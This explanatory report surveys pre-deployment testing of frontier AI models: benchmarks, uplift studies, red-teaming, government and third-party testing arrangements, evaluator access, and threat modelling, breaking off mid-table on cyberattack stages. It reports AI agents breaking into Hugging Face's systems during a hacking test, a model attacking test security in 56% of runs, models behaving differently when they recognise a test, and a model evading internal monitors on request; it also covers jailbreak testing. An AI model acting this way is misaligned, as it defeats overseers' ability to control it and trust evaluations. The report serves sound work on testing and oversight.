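# Pre-deployment testing of AI models since 2024: red-teaming, dangerous-capability benchmarks and threat modelling

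## What is tested before an AI model is released

Pre-deployment testing is the practice of examining an AI model, before its developer releases it, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The harms at issue are severe ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the usual subjects are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, so this is the industry's own account of its practice.)

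The company that builds a model does most of the testing itself and reports it in a system card, a document published alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in it.

### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Testers want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. Each question needs its own tests, often on different versions of the model, and a reassuring result on one is little evidence about the others.

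A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best. A model that refuses a virology question scores the same zero as one that does not know the answer, so Anthropic ran its expert exercises in biology and chemistry mainly on a "helpful-only" copy of Mythos 5.1, an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Even that copy occasionally refused or underperformed, so the scores may be slightly low, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

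Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference between a model's abilities and its safeguards. They have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5.1 relaxes for vetted users. Any dangerous capability that testers find in one is therefore present in the other, but the two differ in how hard a stranger would have to work to reach it.

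Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI built one after AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps unsupervised) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The new test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether they would solve them or attack the security systems around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

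That zero is hard to interpret. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of the newer Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked a concrete choice it made to its treating the situation as a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) highlights the 43% figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the results. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

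Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model's abilities: refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. Testers examine safeguards by attacking them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of being refused, the model would refuse all ten of ten attempts about 41% of the time (0.915 to the tenth power). Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from failures. OpenAI's harder test allows for this by letting attackers adapt over several turns and passing the model only if it withholds unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests for its system card without the filters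 used in the finished product, so the results cover only one layer of protection.

### Four kinds of evidence

Testers draw on benchmarks, uplift studies, red-teaming and expert judgement. They differ a great deal in cost and in how much they can show.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is quick to run and makes models easy to compare. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test contains virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. This is strong evidence that the model knows virology, but much weaker evidence that a person using it could get anything to work in a laboratory. Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have included the answers, a problem called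 contamination. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that set too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they had before. In the design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with or without the model, and testers compare how often they succeed. Such studies are slow and need many participants. Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

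Some exercises resemble uplift studies but do not measure uplift. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This suggests that a model can narrow a gap in expertise, but every team had the model, so there was no baseline for measuring uplift. In the opinion of seven of nine participants, the task would have been impossible without the model.

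Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, as in the jailbreak tests above. Anthropic also uses the term for sessions in which specialists in biological and chemical defence work through catastrophic scenarios with the model to see how much it helps. They rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields.

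Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. A single reviewer can change the overall picture on a panel that small, which is a standing problem with expert judgement. Testers still need that judgement to decide which tasks matter, what score would be worrying, and how to interpret mixed results. Anthropic's reviewers also recorded weaknesses that would not have shown up in a benchmark score: dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when challenged.

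### Choosing the evidence

The evidence a tester should gather depends on the threat model, a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would change the outcome. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, CB-1, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants to produce an existing type of weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team wants to develop a new type but lacks the rare specialist who could make it possible.

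CB-1 and CB-2 call for different tests. A novice with a known weapon in mind lacks ordinary expertise, so for CB-1 it makes sense to compare the model with ordinary experts, as the virology test does. Beating the average expert is very weak evidence that a model has reached CB-2. To test for CB-2, Anthropic used a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences that Dyno Therapeutics had already given to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement among other things. It could not be sure about CB-1, and treated the model as having the capability.

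The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough progression in which testers run expensive tests only when cheaper ones are inconclusive. If a new model scores consistently below one that was safe to release, comparing benchmark scores may be enough. Otherwise, testers can check whether the model removes bottlenecks, the steps that experts think would stop an attacker. Laboratory skill is the standard example. Once no clear bottleneck is left, the remaining option is to simulate a large part of the attack with real people. The Forum adds that practice is messier and that developers often run several kinds of test in parallel.

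### Frameworks and thresholds

In 2023, only a few developers tested for severe harms, and they set their own rules. Governments took up the subject that November at the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and OpenAI published an early company framework in December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they pledged to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to publish frameworks on how they would measure risks. Tech Monitor noted that there was no common definition of a threshold; each company would write its own, with input from outsiders such as governments. More organisations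 had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on its capability thresholds, its tests and how it will act on the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. These policies began as voluntary, and some developers have since written counterparts for new laws in California and the European Union.

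OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model at Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks of every severity on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

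Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations and expert assessments showed a large advance. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test it.

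In further testing led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold.

Meanwhile, other OpenAI staff worked on safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Such actions are a risk even before release, because employees use new models for their own work. OpenAI therefore added alignment evaluations, which test whether the model respects its limits, and the results could block internal use. It also restricted its staff's access to the model at first.

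Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it initially limited access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

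Crossing even the highest threshold delayed parts of the work on Astra and changed the terms of its release, but did not stop the release. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether those terms were strict enough, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran much of the testing and decided for itself when the risk was small enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported in mid-August that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to try, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

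Testers first need the authority to test a model and enough access to do it properly. They then build a threat model and, where the evidence allows, quantify it. Next they choose benchmarks for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, autonomous work, AI research and manipulation, and run the tests, which must be both sound and safe. Uplift studies and attacks on the safeguards take longer and usually involve more people. Only then can the developer weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. How much confidence that decision deserves depends on what these tests can establish.

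## Who tests now, by what authority and with what access

Outsiders usually need the developer's consent to test an AI model before its release. The European Union and China require some testing by law, and California makes large developers publish an account of their testing. The government testers in Washington and London have no legal power to require testing and rely on agreements that developers are free to refuse. In September 2026, a third party easily interrupted the British testers' work.

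### The United States

CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together.

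Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI also renegotiated its two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that both continued under updated memoranda.

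Some of CAISSI's work needs no agreement. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing the AI systems of US adversaries. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Such tests happen too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

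On 2 June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* added a second process alongside CAISI's, led by security agencies. The order concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring that ability and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

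The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished its framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by the deadline. This completed the testing procedure, not a round of tests. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) emphasised that participation is by invitation.

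The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the finished product, which makes the results more relevant to release but leaves less time to fix anything. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described worries that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

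Calling the arrangement voluntary also needs some qualification, because the government can apply pressure in other ways. Before the framework existed, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an export control order. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". A developer that has just seen a competitor withdraw its models has good reason to accept such a request, whether or not it is legally binding.

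On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is also voluntary and created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which may not involve testing the model.

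### Britain and the September 2026 dispute

Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has become the best-known government tester, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model without new legislation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running tests, so AISI influences how others test even when it does not test a model itself.

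Politico first reported on 24 September 2026 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said that the developers were American companies and that this had been policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

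By then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it for now. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

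On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said American developers could again give AISI early access without running afoul of the White House. The interruption is usually put at 17 days, counted from Politico's report, but it began earlier for Mythos 5.1.

The request was less surprising than it looked, because the June order already gave the US government 30 days before a model went to other trusted partners. In August, nobody outside the administration knew whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. AISI had agreements with the developers and had worked with them for years, but neither helped once another government objected.

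### The international network

Ten governments and blocs coordinate their testing through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has no power over developers, and its members take part voluntarily.

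Its three joint exercises were mostly about how to test. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, sticking to a supplied text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method between institutes changed the scores, which makes it harder for one country to simply accept another's results.

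The second exercise, in early 2025, examined safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, thousands of translated prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and tried to get past the models' refusals. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Human reviewers disagreed often enough with the AI model that graded the answers that the institutes recommended keeping people involved.

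In the third, which the network reported in July 2025, institutes tested agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyberattacks. Results depended on settings such as how many attempts an agent got. A pass or fail could also hide the reason for the result, since an agent might fail because a tool broke or succeed by a route the designers had not intended. The network has since published a list of key practices, according to NIST.

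These exercises made it easier for ten institutions to compare their work and helped newer institutes learn. They did not give the network early access to the most capable closed models, and none of them could have delayed a release.

### Where the law comes in

The EU's AI Act is the strongest legal basis for testing in any of these places. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A model is in this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and it can require technical access to a model so that it or independent experts it appoints can evaluate it. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3%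 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission received from independent experts in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's requirements either way. Meta declined to sign that month, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term open to interpretation. The code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

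California relies on disclosure. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third-party evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require developers to use any. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

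*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that California's law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, and that the state then checks what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Checking disclosures requires people who can evaluate a model, and the report concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

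China has required testing for longer than either, though mostly of the content of models' answers rather than their dangerous capabilities. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A technical standard from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The questions cover areas such as political content, discrimination and infringement of rights, so a model could pass easily and still be able to help with a cyberattack.

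Chinese testing for severe harms is newer and voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that included red-teaming. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework for frontier risks and a set of evaluations covering areas such as biology, cyberattacks, deception and AI research. A group of Chinese institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is not a member of the international network.

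### Specialist firms, and testing for ordinary businesses

A few small organisations do much of the outside testing, each covering part of the subject. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for deception and for models that pursue goals of their own. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write the Virology Capabilities Test. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests hacking skills. They work under a contract or a looser agreement with the developer, and the developer decides which model they see and for how long. Laws and codes that encourage outside testing do not entitle any particular evaluator to access.

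In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including banks and hospitals, with 16 specialist testing firms. Participation was voluntary. The firms tested finished applications rather than the underlying models, checking, for instance, whether a tool that summarised medical records left anything out. They found that general benchmarks often missed what mattered in a particular use, that suitable test data rarely existed in advance, and that they sometimes had to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Such testing is useful to the businesses involved, but it does not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

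### How deeply outsiders can test

More organisations test AI models than in 2024, but a count of institutes or evaluations does not show whether they test more deeply. "More than 40 evaluations" could include month-long investigations or a few days of benchmark runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to describe the difference. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time.

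Access to the model is "black-box" when testers can send it prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside. Such access can still include the model's written reasoning, snapshots from earlier in training, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch safety filters off. An institute that must wait for the public release is much worse off, since it faces the product's full safeguards and limits on use.

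"Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings and some ability to change it. Testers might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own, to bring out abilities that prompting misses. They might also see log-probabilities, the numbers from which one can read how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word. Suppose a model would choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. A single attempt shows a right or a wrong answer, and testers need many attempts to get close to the true figure. Log-probabilities can reveal the 60% at once. (The trick works for short answers and is much less use for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.)

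With "white-box" access, testers can examine the model's internal activity, for example to look for signs that it is hiding an ability, and alter that activity to see how the model's behaviour changes. On open models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that testers missed when they could only send prompts. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

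Information from the developer helps testers decide where to look and interpret their results. They can check whether removing dangerous topics from the training data worked if they know which topics were removed, and they can investigate disagreements with the company's own results if they have seen them. OpenAI offered a limited version of this when it assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was better than nothing, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's word.

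The paper combines these into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with written reasoning, training snapshots, a helpful-only version and filters that testers can switch off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and filter responses | AL2 plus full access to internal activity, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
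| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, brief statements about internal results, how safeguards work | AL1 plus tool configurations, settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | AL2 plus detailed composition of the data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
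| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or cases where release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the EU code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide. They acknowledge that this is their own interpretation and that the code allows others.

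AL1 is well above what some testers have received. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AL2 also slightly overstates current practice. The paper's precedents for fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling come from separate arrangements, mostly in 2022 and 2023. They show that companies can provide each kind of access, but not that any tester has had all three together before a release.

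Developers cannot always make up for a lack of one kind of access by giving testers more of another. A week is too short for testers to make use of hundreds of pages of internal reports, and no quantity of documents will reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internal activity. Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a lack of time, because testers need fewer runs.

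### Days instead of weeks

Testers given one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks, try familiar attacks and catch obvious problems. They usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one to an unusual model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. They may miss a dangerous capability, or they may overrate one because they had no chance to check a surprising result.

By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had far less time before release, sometimes days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also said they often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. These testers have an interest in better access, and Axios did not quantify how common the problems were, but their complaints fit the documented case of Sonnet 4.5.

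A usage cap can keep testers from seeing a model's worst behaviours, which may be rare. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When an agent works for hours on each task, testers may be unable to complete that many runs in a week, even with a dedicated connection.

Money is also a constraint. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. He said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

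Longer access before release would not address every risk. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. The break-in at Hugging Face lends his argument some support, since OpenAI's models carried it out during a test. On this view, outsiders should start testing during training. That would require much closer cooperation than a 20-day access window does, and developers would have to show outsiders unfinished models.

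### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to limit access, chiefly security. A helpful-only model will assist an attacker as readily as a tester. Someone who learns exactly where a safety filter fails knows how to get past it, so an evaluator's notes are worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk to commercial secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

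Outside tests also take up the developer's staff time, often in the hectic weeks before a launch, because staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise. A 20-day window might delay a release, or the developer might keep improving the model in the meantime, so that testers examine a version quite different from the one people will use.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems when giving auditors access. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets them run certain internal analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record every action. A named contact at the company and a standard set of terms would save some of the time now spent negotiating each arrangement. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could provide AL2 today without significant security risks.

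That seems plausible for log-probabilities and test settings, but less obvious for fine-tuning a model near a dangerous threshold, where one careless evaluator could do a lot of damage. Newer technical solutions also have limits. A secure enclave, for example, protects both the model and the tester's questions by running them in a sealed part of a computer, but it still requires everyone to be online at once. CAISSI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for this kind of private access.

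### Independence

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it sharply, because they risk losing access to its next model. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Chan saw the short testing windows and limited connections as consequences of this arrangement.

Payment can add to the problem, because a firm that depends on developers for its income has a more direct interest in keeping them happy. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. A paid firm's results may still be right, but a reader should know who paid, who chose the tests, and whether the developer could edit or block the findings. With lasting access to the same version of a model, other researchers could repeat a test and see whether a company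 had published only its most flattering runs.

Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they answer to politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at CAISI, the US centre, would move to the White House. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the US administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of AISI's. It had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress asked why.

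Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. CAISSI still publishes guidance on methods, including a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until February 2027. This guidance helps others test well, but outsiders would need to see the results of CAISSI's own tests to judge either its independence or the models.

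## Building a threat model

A tester with 20 working days and a copy of the model without safeguards still has to decide what to look for. "Could this model help with a cyberattack?" is too vague to test, because almost any capable model could help with some part of one, even if only by editing an email. A threat model narrows the question to a specific attacker, a specific target and a specific obstacle that the AI model might remove.

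The published methods use different vocabularies but share most of these steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Describe who might cause it, with their skills, resources and motives.
3. Break the route to the harm into stages.
4. Find the stages that stop or slow most attempts today.
5. Ask which of those stages a model could ease.
6. Turn each into a question that a test can answer, and decide beforehand what result would be worrying.

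The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as iterative in practice. Developers start from past cases and experts' views of what future models will be able to do, and later tests may show that they identified the wrong obstacle.

### The harm and the attacker

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit Ireland's public health service in 2021. A tester modelling this kind of attack could define the harm as a criminal group locking the computers of a large hospital network for at least a week. "Serious cyber harm" would cover the same event, but it doesn't specify the victim or the scale, so testers couldn't tell which scenarios count.

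Developers are often vague about the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety frameworks. The AI company Magic described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details affect how a test should be designed. For instance, whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100 depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

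Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Extends what the field thought possible | Whether testers only write prompts or also fine-tune the model |
| Knowledge of the subject | None that is relevant | Mastery | Who takes part, and which steps testers supply ready-made |
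| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Single sessions, or long projects with divided work |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Which software and equipment testers provide |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget for the test |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | How long the test runs, including time to get used to it |

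One of Zhang's two worked profiles suits the hospital example. It describes a gang of five people who want money and have no formal leader. They have commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, and at most a week. They know little about any particular target.

The other profile is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory, little money and several months. Both might be called "moderately capable", but the gang needs information about its target from a model, while the microbiologist already has specialist knowledge and would gain more from help with planning. Zhang therefore suggests knowledge tests over several sessions for the gang, and long planning tasks with expert participants for the microbiologist.

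The scheme's six attributes don't include motive, which determines which harms an attacker would want to cause, so a tester has to add it separately. The tiers can also be hard to apply. For example, Zhang describes the gang's infrastructure as rented but puts it in the tier for infrastructure that the attacker owns and controls.

Zhang focused mainly on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair a filter, watch for misuse or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, so the threat model has to cover anyone who might use the model for as long as copies exist. Technical skill also becomes a weaker barrier, because one expert can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to remove them. Yet Zhang found that, as of April 2026, major open-weight developers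 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not publicly described the attackers they worry about.

### Where attacks get stuck

Google DeepMind offers the most concrete method for the middle steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on real breaches. It identifies seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws, and breaks them down using the "cyber kill chain", a list of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

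They then looked for bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the one on Ireland's health service. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

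| Stage | In the hospital example | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The gang learns which systems the hospitals use | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | It prepares the ransomware | 9 | 35.9% |
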